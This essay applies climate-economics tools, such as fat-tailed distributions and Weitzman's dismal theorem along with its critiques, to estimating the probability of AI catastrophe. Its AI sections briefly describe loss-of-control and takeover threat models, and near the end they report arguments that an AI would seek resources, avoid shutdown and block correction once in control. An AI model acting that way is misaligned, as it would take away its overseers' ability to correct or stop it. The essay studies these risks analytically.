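# Methods from Climate Science for Estimating the Risk of AI Catastrophe

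## Why climate and AI pose similar problems of estimation

Climate scientists and climate economists have long made numerical estimates of disasters that nobody has observed. They estimate how much warming would follow from a given amount of carbon dioxide, how likely the worst outcomes are, and how much people should pay to avoid them. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same kind of question about how likely an AI catastrophe is. An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss, caused by AI.

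Researchers cannot estimate the risk of catastrophe from climate change or AI by counting past cases. Insurers can price the risk of house fires because houses burn every day, but no industrial society has lived through 10°C of warming, and no AI system has destroyed a civilization. Climate researchers have found that evidence constrains estimates of moderate outcomes far better than estimates of extreme ones, even though the choice of policy can depend on the extreme ones.

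In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen disasters whose worst case might rival that of climate change. The list also included pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation. He thought climate change was the most serious of these risks, but conceded that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

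### Distributions and their tails

A probability distribution sets out the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. For a fair die, each face has a one in six chance. For a quantity that can take any value, such as a temperature, the distribution is a curve, and the area under the curve between two values is the chance that the quantity falls between them. The tail is the far end of the curve, where the extreme values lie.

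A thin tail falls off at least exponentially, so that each further step outward cuts the probability by at least a constant factor. The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has thin tails, and adult height roughly follows it: nobody is twice as tall as the average. In a fat tail, extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Hurricane damage is an example. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, describe their own attempt to fit a normal curve to the damage from US hurricanes. The best fit put only 1% of storms above $31.1 billion, yet three of the 71 most recent storms up to 2017 had exceeded that figure. They also point out that records behave differently under the two kinds of tail. A new record in the 100-metre dash usually lands close to the old one, whereas with a fat tail the worst case so far is a poor guide to the next. (Usage varies. Conte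 and Kelly keep "fat" for the power laws described below, while Weitzman applies it to anything slower than exponential.)

The standard example of a fat-tailed distribution is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding a value *x* is proportional to $x^{-k}$ for some fixed *k*. Doubling *x* divides the chance by $2^k$, however large *x* already is. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares a power law with a normal curve for climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Weitzman set both curves to give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The table extends the comparison to multiples of the median, using the formulas in his lecture slides, *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011).

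| Climate sensitivity above | Multiple of the median | Power law | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 4.5°C | 1.5 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |
| 6°C | 2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 52 |
| 9°C | 3 | 1 in 52 | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 12°C | 4 | about 1 in 120 | about 1 in 4 billion |

(Weitzman's own table includes 8°C, where it has 0.003 for the normal curve. That looks like a misprint, since his formula yields about 0.0003.)

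The two curves agree by construction at 3°C and 4.5°C, but at 12°C they differ by a factor of about 30 million. Weitzman called any such curve-fitting above 4.5°C "little more than conjectural speculation". He wanted to show how much can depend on a modelling choice that looks almost casual.

### What a bad outcome costs

Expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected cost of $1,000. That treats every dollar alike, although a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Expected utility corrects for this by averaging how much the outcomes matter to the person instead of their size in money. Economists often use the function

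$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

where *C* is consumption and *η* is relative risk aversion, a number for how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as people become poorer. Weitzman considered 2 a plausible value. With *η* = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. Suppose that person faces even odds of living on $50,000 or $150,000 a year. The expected value is $100,000, but they would be just as content with a certain $75,000.

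Including deaths in the same calculation requires the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments pay to reduce small risks of death, expressed per death avoided. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, they together spend $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This value applies only to small changes in risk, and nobody would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death. Weitzman put it very roughly at a hundred times a person's consumption. He then extended the idea to the value of civilization as a whole, which he presumed to be much higher and which nobody knows how to measure.

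Worse outcomes are less likely but do more harm, so the expected harm depends on whether probability falls faster than harm rises. Weitzman's dismal theorem concerns the case where the tail is fat and the harm has no upper limit, so that harm can rise faster than probability falls.

All of these calculations start from a known distribution. Someone about to toss a fair coin does not know the result but does know the odds. If the coin is bent, the odds are unknown too, and a few trial tosses give only a rough estimate of them. Structural uncertainty means not knowing the parameters or form of the process that produces the outcomes. Weitzman criticized economists for treating the climate as if they knew both.

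Deep uncertainty is a broader term. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which 195 governments commission assessments of climate research, uses it when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) traces how the panel came to rely on the idea. A town planning a flood wall can face all three problems at once. Its engineers may disagree about which rainfall model to trust and how likely a severe flood is, and its residents may disagree about whether the wall should protect houses or wetland.

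### From emissions to damage

The climate problem is a chain of four links, from emissions to concentration to warming to damage. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects carbon dioxide emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, of which 38.2 billion come from fossil fuels and the rest from changes in land use such as deforestation. Land and ocean have absorbed 49% of human emissions over the past decade, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Most of the rest stays in the air. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) estimates that the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide will average about 427.7 parts per million in 2026, up from about 278 in 1750.

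A higher concentration warms the planet. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) reports that the first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C warmer than the 1850 to 1900 average. How much warming will eventually follow depends on climate sensitivity. In 2007, when Weitzman was writing, the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3°C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C. Researchers have since narrowed the uncertainty.

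Damage is the least certain part of a climate risk estimate. Researchers have to translate global warming into local weather, then into harm to crops, coasts and health, and then into a loss of welfare they can compare with the cost of cutting emissions. Conte and Kelly note that little or no evidence exists on how most economies would perform after 7°C of warming or more. Errors also compound across these steps, so even someone who knew the climate sensitivity exactly could not say how much damage extreme warming would cause.

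### What counts as an AI catastrophe

No agreed chain of this kind exists for AI. Researchers usually distinguish several routes to disaster. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) gives the example of malicious actors using it to design biological or cyber weapons beyond their present skill, and also mentions large-scale surveillance and control by states or private actors. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot stop or correct them. Humans might also lose influence gradually, as companies, governments and individuals hand over work and decisions in steps that are perhaps sensible on their own, until people can no longer take them back. This route is hard to date because it requires no attack or single failure.

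Any of these could also end in harm well short of catastrophe. The American judge Richard Posner, whose definition Weitzman borrowed, reserved "catastrophe" for events that people believe to have a very low probability. This report uses the word without implying that the event is unlikely, because people disagree about whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is low.

The informal name for that probability is "p(doom)". Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% is reporting a degree of belief, not a frequency from a set of cases. The term has no fixed definition. "Doom" may mean that everyone dies, or that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. The period may be ten years, a century or unlimited. Some people estimate the danger assuming that somebody will build AI far more capable than humans, while others account for the chance that nobody does. Some assume that safety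 efforts continue as they are, and others allow for a stronger response. Two people who both say 10% may therefore disagree widely about the risk, which is one reason surveys and forecasting tournaments specify the event and the deadline.

### Four questions to ask of a method

A method developed for climate may depend on features of the climate problem that AI lacks. Four questions help to find them:

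1. Is there a tested theory of the process?
2. Do data bear on the extreme outcomes?
3. Is the outcome a measurable quantity or a yes-or-no event?
4. Can analysts describe the hazard separately from people's response to it?

Climate has its strongest theory in the middle of the chain. In a simple version, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. Feedbacks amplify this, as when ice melts and exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. If *g* is the strength of the feedbacks, climate sensitivity is

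$$S = \frac{1.2}{1-g}$$

so that *g* = 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C. The formula does more than produce an estimate. It explains why the upper tail is long: a small error in *g* matters far more when *g* is already high. AI has nothing equivalent. Developers know their training procedures in detail, but no tested equation connects those procedures to the chance of a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues think the trouble goes deeper than missing probabilities, because analysts cannot even list the events that need them. For extinction that is only partly right. Anyone can say what extinction is, and what nobody can list is the ways of getting there. The contrast with climate also fades toward the economic end of the chain, where theory is weak too.

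Climate researchers have more data than AI researchers, but their advantage is smaller for the extreme outcomes that matter most. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice preserve a record of carbon dioxide levels over 800,000 years, during which, Weitzman noted, the concentration never passed 300 parts per million. It is now more than 40% above that level, outside the range the record covers. Older evidence covers hotter periods, including parts of the Eocene, between about 55 and 34 million years ago, that were very roughly 10°C warmer than today, but greenhouse gases built up far more slowly then. Finite records contain few rare outcomes, so researchers can learn much less from them about rare outcomes than about common ones. The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate because astronomers know something about their orbits and how often large ones have struck.

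No AI catastrophe has happened, so the available evidence concerns steps that could lead to one. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 RAND study in which teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. This is evidence about one step in one route to catastrophe, and it comes from models that developers have long since surpassed. The study does not show whether the same teams would have done better with more time or found some other way to cause harm.

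The form of the outcome affects what a forecaster can learn from being wrong. Temperature is a quantity that can be measured every day, so the makers of a model that runs half a degree too warm can see the error and correct it. Extinction either happens or does not. If one forecaster gives it a 1% chance this year and another gives it 0.01%, a year without extinction barely favours one forecast over the other. The difference between climate and AI is not absolute, because climate also has tipping points, beyond which a system such as an ice sheet moves to a different state largely under its own momentum, and AI also causes lesser harms that analysts can count in money or lives. Counting harms also requires institutions. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make the side effects of drugs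 comparable. Some of what looks unmeasurable about AI may therefore just not have been measured yet.

Emissions depend on what people do, whereas climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, is the same whatever anyone believes about it. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because of solar and wind power and partly because the conflict with Iran has disrupted the oil supply. No one could have predicted this with a physical model. Climate researchers therefore estimate how the planet would respond to a given path of emissions, without predicting which path people will take. When the IPCC published new emissions scenarios in 2000, the writing team refused to assign them probabilities, despite pressure to do so. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports that this was partly because technological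 and social systems are "reflexive", meaning that people react to what they expect and so change it.

It is much harder to find a part of the AI problem that stays fixed while people decide what to do. Developers build the hazard, and they can redesign, delay or abandon it in response to a warning. Users also shape it, since they may find applications for a model that its developers never tested. Competitors and governments react in turn. An estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe therefore contains a forecast of what all these people will do, including how they will respond to the estimate.

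## The dismal theorem and its disputed premises

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a policy with the expected harm it prevents, so that expected harm must be finite. Weitzman's dismal theorem of 2009 shows that it may not be if people have to learn from limited data how widely outcomes vary, and nothing limits how bad the outcomes can be. The value of protecting the future is then either infinite or dependent on the worst outcome the analyst chooses to include.

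Weitzman combined two earlier results. The econometrician John Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that small changes in a distribution can determine whether expected utility is finite under the standard utility function, which assumes constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Michael Schwarz showed in a 1999 doctoral thesis that learning about an unknown spread from finite data leads to power-law tails. Economists have mostly accepted the mathematics but disputed the premises.

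### From an unknown spread to an infinite price

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption, *C*, is what remains after climate damage, as a multiple of present consumption. He works with its logarithm, $Y = \ln C$. If *Y* is 0, people in the future consume as much as people do now. If *Y* is −2.3, they consume a tenth as much, and if it is −4.6, a hundredth.

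With relative risk aversion *η*, an extra unit of consumption is worth $C^{-\eta}$ to someone who consumes *C*, which is the same as $e^{-\eta Y}$. With *η* = 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much to someone with a hundredth. The theorem is about a price, namely how much people today should give up to hand the future one guaranteed extra unit. That price is the average value of the unit over all possible futures:

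$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

Here *f*(*y*) is the probability density of *Y*, and *β* is a discount factor for the passage of time. Weitzman treats the price as a general index of the cost of uncertainty about the future.

Suppose first that *Y* is normally distributed with a known mean *μ* and a known standard deviation *s*. The integral then equals $\beta e^{-\eta\mu + \eta^2 s^2/2}$, which is finite however large *s* is. Economists routinely use this formula, for example to explain interest rates.

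But nobody knows *s* for the climate. It has roughly the role of climate sensitivity, a multiplier that turns the same shock into a small loss or a huge one. In the model, people learn about *s* from *n* independent observations of *Y*. They start from a prior, which sets out how plausible they found each value of *s* before seeing any data, and Weitzman makes the prior proportional to $s^{-m}$. He chose a power law because a person who knows nothing about *s* should reach the same decision whatever units they measure it in, and only power laws have that property. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. Averaging the normal curve over all the values of *s* that remain possible gives

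$$f(y) \propto \left[1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{n v}\right]^{-(n+m)/2}$$

where *v* is the variance of the observations. This is a Student-t distribution. Near the middle it looks almost exactly like a bell curve, but far out it shrinks only as $|y|^{-(n+m)}$. Each normal curve in the mixture has a thin tail, but the mixture has a fat one, because the few very wide curves supply nearly all of the extreme outcomes.

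As *y* goes to minus infinity, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability of *y* shrinks as a power. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the integral is infinite. More data make the power steeper but never turn it into an exponential. The table shows a case with ten observations whose standard deviation is 0.5 around a known mean of zero, with *m* = 1 and *η* = 2. Both curves peak at 1.

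| Future consumption | Value of an extra unit | Height of Student-t curve | Value × Student-t | Value × normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 100 | 0.0019 | 0.19 | 0.0025 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.042 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.068 | 4 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 41 | below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |

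With the Student-t curve, the product falls until consumption is about 0.7% of today's, then rises without limit. With 100 observations instead of ten, it would fall until consumption was about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's, or far less than a cent a year for the entire world economy. The infinite result is mathematically sound, but it can come from levels of consumption that have no physical meaning.

Weitzman's proof covers a very wide class of distributions, of which the normal curve is the easiest case. The class includes distributions that would exclude outcomes beyond some limit if *s* were known. The proof also covers any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number.

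### Where to stop counting

Weitzman did not think that anyone should pay an infinite price. He put a floor, *D*, under consumption, below which people die, and he tied the floor to the value of a statistical life. With *η* = 2, and with the utility of death set at zero, someone who consumes *C* has utility $1/D - 1/C$. At today's consumption of 1 that is $1/D - 1$, which is what the person loses by dying. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 1 to them, so they would want $1/D - 1$ units of consumption per unit of extra risk. If *λ* is the value of a statistical life as a multiple of consumption, then *λ* = 1/*D* − 1, and so

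$$D = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Weitzman's rough figure for one human life is a *λ* of 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. For civilization he tried 1,000, which puts it at 0.1%. The exact theorem is that, for any *n* and *m*, the price grows without limit as *λ* increases and the floor falls toward zero.

The floor's practical importance depends on how much people know. The next table gives the price without discounting, under the same assumptions as the previous table. Below the floor, the value of an extra unit stays constant, as in Weitzman's model.

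| | Floor at 1/100 | Floor at 1/1,000 | Floor at 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* known to be 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ten observations | 2.1 | 2.2 | about 70 |
| Three observations | 24 | about 540 | about 60 million |

With ten observations, two analysts could disagree tenfold about the value of civilization and still get nearly the same price, but with three, the price depends mostly on the floor. The result therefore depends heavily on whether climate is more like the second row or the third, which can't be settled by the theorem. Weitzman thought of *n* loosely as the number of scientific studies and of *m* as the strength of prior knowledge. He considered both low for extreme warming, but he considered *m* high for genetically modified crops, because natural selection has tried countless combinations of genes and few of them took over. However, he had no way to count independent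 observations. Climate studies share data and methods, so twenty of them may be worth far fewer than twenty independent observations.

He accepted that with any fixed floor, enough data would bring the price to its true value. But he objected that analysts cut off the tail without knowing whether they had enough data, and he wanted the burden of proof to fall on them. One of his examples shows how much the floor can matter. Suppose a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5% chance of happening. With *η* = 2 and *λ* = 1,000, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. With *λ* = 100, the figure is 33%.

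### The odds of extreme warming

The theorem contains no climate data. To suggest that it might matter in practice, Weitzman estimated that if governments tightened emissions policy only gradually, warming in about two centuries would have a 5% chance of exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C.

Weitzman started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had cited in 2007. The level that sensitivity had only a 5% chance of exceeding averaged 7°C across the studies, and he estimated the 1% level at 10°C by looking at the curves. He then added a feedback that the studies had left out, the carbon dioxide and methane that warming releases from soils and permafrost. Margaret Torn and John Harte had estimated that this adds 0.067 to the feedback strength *g* in the formula $S = 1.2/(1-g)$. The addition raises a sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and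 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the last two results down and assumed that carbon dioxide would double and stay doubled long enough for warming to roughly match sensitivity. He called the results "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

The economist William Nordhaus built DICE, perhaps the best-known economic model of climate change. His draft reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), criticized Weitzman for averaging the upper limits of 22 studies. Averaging upper limits is correct only if the studies all use the same data. Combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty. In Nordhaus's example, one study has ten observations of some quantity and another has 10,000, and averaging their upper limits gives a figure more than fifteen times too high. He also noticed that one of the 22 studies had an infinite upper limit at the 5% level,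 so the average would have been infinite too if Weitzman had not substituted 8.2°C from elsewhere in the IPCC report.

Nordhaus was right about the method, but the studies were not fully independent, so the best estimate probably lay between the two treatments. He also objected that Weitzman had no empirical basis for the added feedback. This overlooks Torn and Harte's work, although Weitzman did not say how fast the extra carbon would escape. Later evidence has made very high climate sensitivities look less likely. The theorem would hold even at much lower odds, but the case for applying it to climate policy would be weaker.

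### Utility near zero consumption

If *η* is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. No finite benefit can then make up for even the smallest chance of having nothing. Nordhaus gave the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Someone with this utility function would want the money spent whether the chance of impact were one in ten billion or $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, likewise objected that with fat tails and this utility function, people should be willing to sacrifice close to 100% of GDP to reduce emissions. He argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to be unlimited, and that once it has a limit, its expected value is finite under any distribution.

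Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, raised the more basic problem that infinite expected utilities contradict the expected utility theory Weitzman was applying. One of that theory's axioms about consistent choice requires, roughly, that if you prefer a good option to a slightly worse one, adding a small enough chance of disaster to the good option will not reverse your preference. But if the disaster has an expected utility of minus infinity, no chance is small enough. Analysts must therefore either exclude fat-tailed gambles or use a bounded utility function.

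An early example of this difficulty is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet Gabriel Cramer remarked in 1728 that no reasonable person would pay 20 ducats to play. Leonard Savage, whose axioms extend expected utility theory to cases where the probabilities are not given, at first thought limits on utility were reasonable but mathematically awkward. He seems to have realised only later that his own axioms required them.

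Arrow and Priebsch bounded utility both above and below, which goes with relative risk aversion that rises as people get richer. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, used a related family of utility functions that in effect give everyone a small reserve to fall back on, so utility at zero consumption is very low but finite. He found that, for a plausible range of parameters, the choice of policy then depends relatively little on the tail. He thought that only the objections about utility held up against the theorem.

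In his 2011 answer to the critics, Weitzman called infinity "a side show". He argued that anyone can replace it with a large finite number, but that the result then depends on how they choose the number. In an example that he admitted had serious flaws, Americans value a statistical life at $10 million and earn $50,000 a year, so a life is worth 200 years of income. Suppose that greenhouse gases reach 800 parts per million, that this brings a one in 20 chance of 10°C of warming, and that such warming would end humanity. Each person should then pay about ten years of income to avoid it. The warming would be centuries away, which lowers the figure, but it would kill everyone rather than one person, which raises it, perhaps by a lot. The starting value of a life had itself roughly doubled since his 2009 paper, which used about 100 times consumption instead of 200 times income. The reply makes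 the theorem much less dramatic, and how well its point about sensitivity holds depends on the range of floors in dispute. In the ten-observation case above, the price barely changes between floors of 1/100 and 1/1,000, but it rises more than thirtyfold if the floor drops to a millionth.

How much a society should pay to avoid a catastrophe may not follow from how much individuals would pay. Millner showed that even if every person's utility has a lower limit, a measure of social welfare built from their preferences may have none, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the measure even when they are a vanishing share of the population. He also pointed out that economists on both sides of the debate had implicitly judged outcomes by average welfare, which works poorly when a catastrophe changes population size.

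The problem also arises outside climate. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) studied someone, such as an investor, who controls a growth process over a long period and maximises expected utility. They found that this person's best actions are generally responses to arbitrarily unlikely events.

### Which tail has to be fat

A fat tail alone does not produce an infinity. Nordhaus showed this with a version of the problem that a reader can check by hand. Let the probability density of consumption near zero be proportional to $c^k$, so that a larger *k* makes very low consumption rarer. (This *k* has nothing to do with the exponent *m* of the prior, which Weitzman also called *k*.) Utility is proportional to $-c^{1-\eta}$, so each level of consumption contributes an amount proportional to $-c^{1+k-\eta}$ to expected utility. Adding up a power of *c* all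 the way down to zero gives a finite total only if the power is greater than −1. Expected utility is therefore finite if

$$2 + k - \eta > 0$$

The value of an extra unit, $c^{-\eta}$, is one power steeper, so its expected value is finite only if

$$1 + k - \eta > 0$$

With *η* = 2 and *k* = 1.5, the two expressions are 1.5 and 0.5, and both expected values are finite. With *η* = 3.5 and *k* = 1, the expressions are −0.5 and −1.5, and neither expected value is finite. Nordhaus concluded that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very strong.

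But Nordhaus's density describes consumption, while Weitzman's describes its logarithm. Nordhaus's $c^k$ becomes $e^{(k+1)y}$ when written in terms of $y = \ln c$, and this counts as thin because it falls off exponentially. Weitzman's Student-t density, written in terms of consumption, behaves almost like $c^k$ with *k* = −1, which fails Nordhaus's second condition for every positive *η*.

The two assumptions imply very different probabilities for extreme losses. In Nordhaus's version with *k* = 1.5, every further tenfold drop in consumption is about 300 times less likely. In Weitzman's version with ten observations, consumption below 1/10,000 of today's is about 700 times less likely than consumption below 1/100, and consumption below 1/100,000,000 is only about 900 times less likely than that. It is hard to think of evidence that could show which assumption is right for losses this large.

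To test whether the theorem applies in practice, Nordhaus collected data on output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and examined how far it fell over ten-year periods. It fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. He fitted a power law with an exponent of 4.2 to all falls above about 15%, and another with an exponent of 2.4 to falls above 70%. Taking the exponent to be roughly 3, he concluded that the theorem would apply only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

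That threshold appears to be one too high. The exponents Nordhaus estimated describe the chance of falling below a given level, whereas *k* is the exponent of the density, which is one lower. An estimated exponent of 3 therefore means *k* = 2 and a threshold of 3. For the worst falls, the threshold would be about 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75, so Weitzman's preferred value for risk aversion, 2, is within one standard error of it. The most extreme observations also come from a single country, Liberia. Unlike the whole world, a collapsing country can get food and aid from its neighbours. The evidence still favours Nordhaus, but less strongly than he suggested.

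The critics also questioned the statistics behind Weitzman's tail. Nordhaus objected that scientists learn about climate sensitivity largely from physics and do not begin in total ignorance. Millner saw no good reason why something like climate sensitivity should set the spread of consumption growth. He added that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard rule for representing ignorance, gives a prior that falls exponentially in *s*, and he thought this would make the tail thin. But when the observations follow a normal curve, the average price is still infinite under this prior, because the price for a known *s* contains $e^{\eta^2 s^2/2}$, which outgrows any exponential in *s*. For the average to be finite, the prior would have to fall about as fast as a narrow bell curve, or stop at some maximum.

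### Limits on warming and limits on damage

Nordhaus tried to supply a maximum. Ice from Vostok in Antarctica records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years, and the two rise and fall together. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide. A simple statistical fit that attributes the whole relationship to carbon dioxide should therefore exaggerate its effect, so the result can serve as an upper limit. After adjusting for polar regions warming more than the rest of the planet, Nordhaus got 10.8°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

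A cap of that kind can remove the infinity and still allow for catastrophic outcomes. In his 2011 article, Weitzman cited a study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, which estimated that with 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person after about six hours of exposure.

Millner described a physical reason for a different cap. The oceans delay the eventual warming for longer when climate sensitivity is high. In a simple model, warming *t* years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide is

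$$T(t) = S\left[1 - e^{-K\sqrt{t}/S}\right]$$

where *K* is a constant. As *S* grows without limit, *T*(*t*) approaches $K\sqrt{t}$, so warming at any given date has a maximum even if sensitivity has none.

He did not think this was enough to dismiss the theorem. The maximum warming keeps rising with time, and consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature. The usual damage functions rule this out only because of their mathematical form, which implies that people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If there is any chance of zero consumption and *η* is at least 1, expected utility is minus infinity, even without a fat tail. The argument then depends entirely on how bad zero consumption is, so a cap on warming cannot settle it unless the objections about utility are also answered.

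### A theorem without a policy

Weitzman's integral contains nothing that a government could choose. Nordhaus thought this a serious gap, and others had already made a sharper version of the point. The infinite price applies to the first tiny unit that people hand to the future, so it does not mean that they should hand over everything.

Suppose, for example, that future consumption will be the same as today's except for a small chance that it will be zero, and that people can store goods with complete safety. With *η* = 2 and no discounting, the first unit stored is infinitely valuable however small the chance is, because it may be all that someone has. The value of further units drops quickly. The best amount to store is about 13% of today's consumption if the chance of zero is 1%, and about 3% if it is one in 10,000. Larry Karp, and separately John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, argued from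 results like these that the theorem has little relevance to policy.

Millner replied that nobody can store consumption safely against climate change, since catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. He extended the theorem to cover this. Let the density of warming fall as $T^{-g}$ at high temperatures, where a stricter policy may increase *g*, and let consumption fall as $T^{-\gamma}$. Expected utility is finite only if

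$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta - 1)$$

DICE has *γ* = 2, and a well-known model of climate feedbacks gives *g* = 2. With these values, expected utility is finite only if *η* is below 1.5. If a strict enough policy raised *g* past the threshold, the best policy would be at least that strict. If no policy could, every option would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the calculation could not rank them. In that case, moving the cutoff outward step by step would favour spending everything on prevention, if it favoured anything.

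Nordhaus's more practical test is whether the best policy changes as analysts include rarer and rarer events. He imagined a town deciding how far from a fault line to allow building. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century, it chooses 100 metres. Under tail irrelevance, planning for rarer earthquakes leaves that distance much the same. Under weak tail dominance, the distance grows but eventually settles. Under strong tail dominance, it goes to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, so no best policy exists.

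The test can give different answers for an outcome and for a policy. Asteroids might make the expected loss infinite, but if nothing can stop the largest ones, those should not affect how much anyone spends on stopping asteroids. This seems the most useful idea in the exchange, because a decision depends on how policies differ, not on how bad the future is under all of them. Nordhaus found no convincing case of strong tail dominance in climate change. His published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

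Weitzman argued that policymakers who give equal odds to his fat-tailed model and someone else's thin-tailed one should favor his when setting policy, for the same reason that a homeowner buys fire insurance even if one of two equally credible advisers calls it unnecessary. The comparison works for a house because the loss is limited to what the house is worth. If the loss were unlimited, policymakers would have to favor his model even if its odds were one in a trillion, and they would have to do the same for anyone else who proposed an unlimited disaster.

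Weitzman's practical advice was more moderate than his theorem. He wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about the extremes and be open about how much the results changed. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), he also called for research into ways of cooling the planet quickly in an emergency, because carbon dioxide stays in the air too long for emissions cuts to work at the last minute. Nordhaus agreed that tail events deserve careful attention, even if climate change turned out not to be the dismal case. The other candidates he listed ranged from earthquakes and financial meltdowns to asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

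## Applying the theorem to an all-or-nothing catastrophe

Weitzman compared climate change with asteroids and genetically modified crops by asking how much people know about the worst outcomes of each. He did not analyse the "runaway computer systems" on his list of disasters, but the same question is worth asking about AI.

### How AI does on Weitzman's test

In Weitzman's model, more data (*n*) or stronger prior knowledge (*m*) makes the tail fall faster. He thought *n* was high for asteroids. An asteroid of the size that hits Earth once every 100 million years has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of hitting in the next two centuries. Weitzman's 1% chance of more than 20°C of warming is 5,000 times as high, a ratio he rounded to 10,000.

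He thought modified crops had a high *m*, mainly because of his argument from natural selection. He added that "superweeds" had so far been a minor problem for farmers, and that breeders can insert genes that stop a crop from reproducing. He thought climate change was low on both counts because nobody had ever added so much greenhouse gas to the air so quickly.

AI seems to be low on both counts too. People have used software for decades without a catastrophe, but nearly all of it was too weak to cause one. Current models are closer to the systems that worry people, but developers train them with similar methods on overlapping data, so a hundred models may amount to only a few independent observations. Humanity's long survival doesn't help much either. Under natural risks alone, humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec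 and Prettner, 2026), but AI was absent for almost all of the history behind that estimate.

As for *m*, nobody has found a principle that limits the danger from AI in the way natural selection may limit the danger from crops. The best-known theoretical arguments instead give reasons to expect danger. Growiec and Prettner list several, including that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that a system with almost any open-ended goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Even if these arguments are right, they do not yield a probability.

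Weitzman also considered whether people could learn and change course. He thought a slow disaster makes this easier, although the centuries-long delays in the climate system make it harder. Developers can quickly withdraw an AI model if they notice a problem in time. But Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI system that had taken control would prevent anyone from correcting it.

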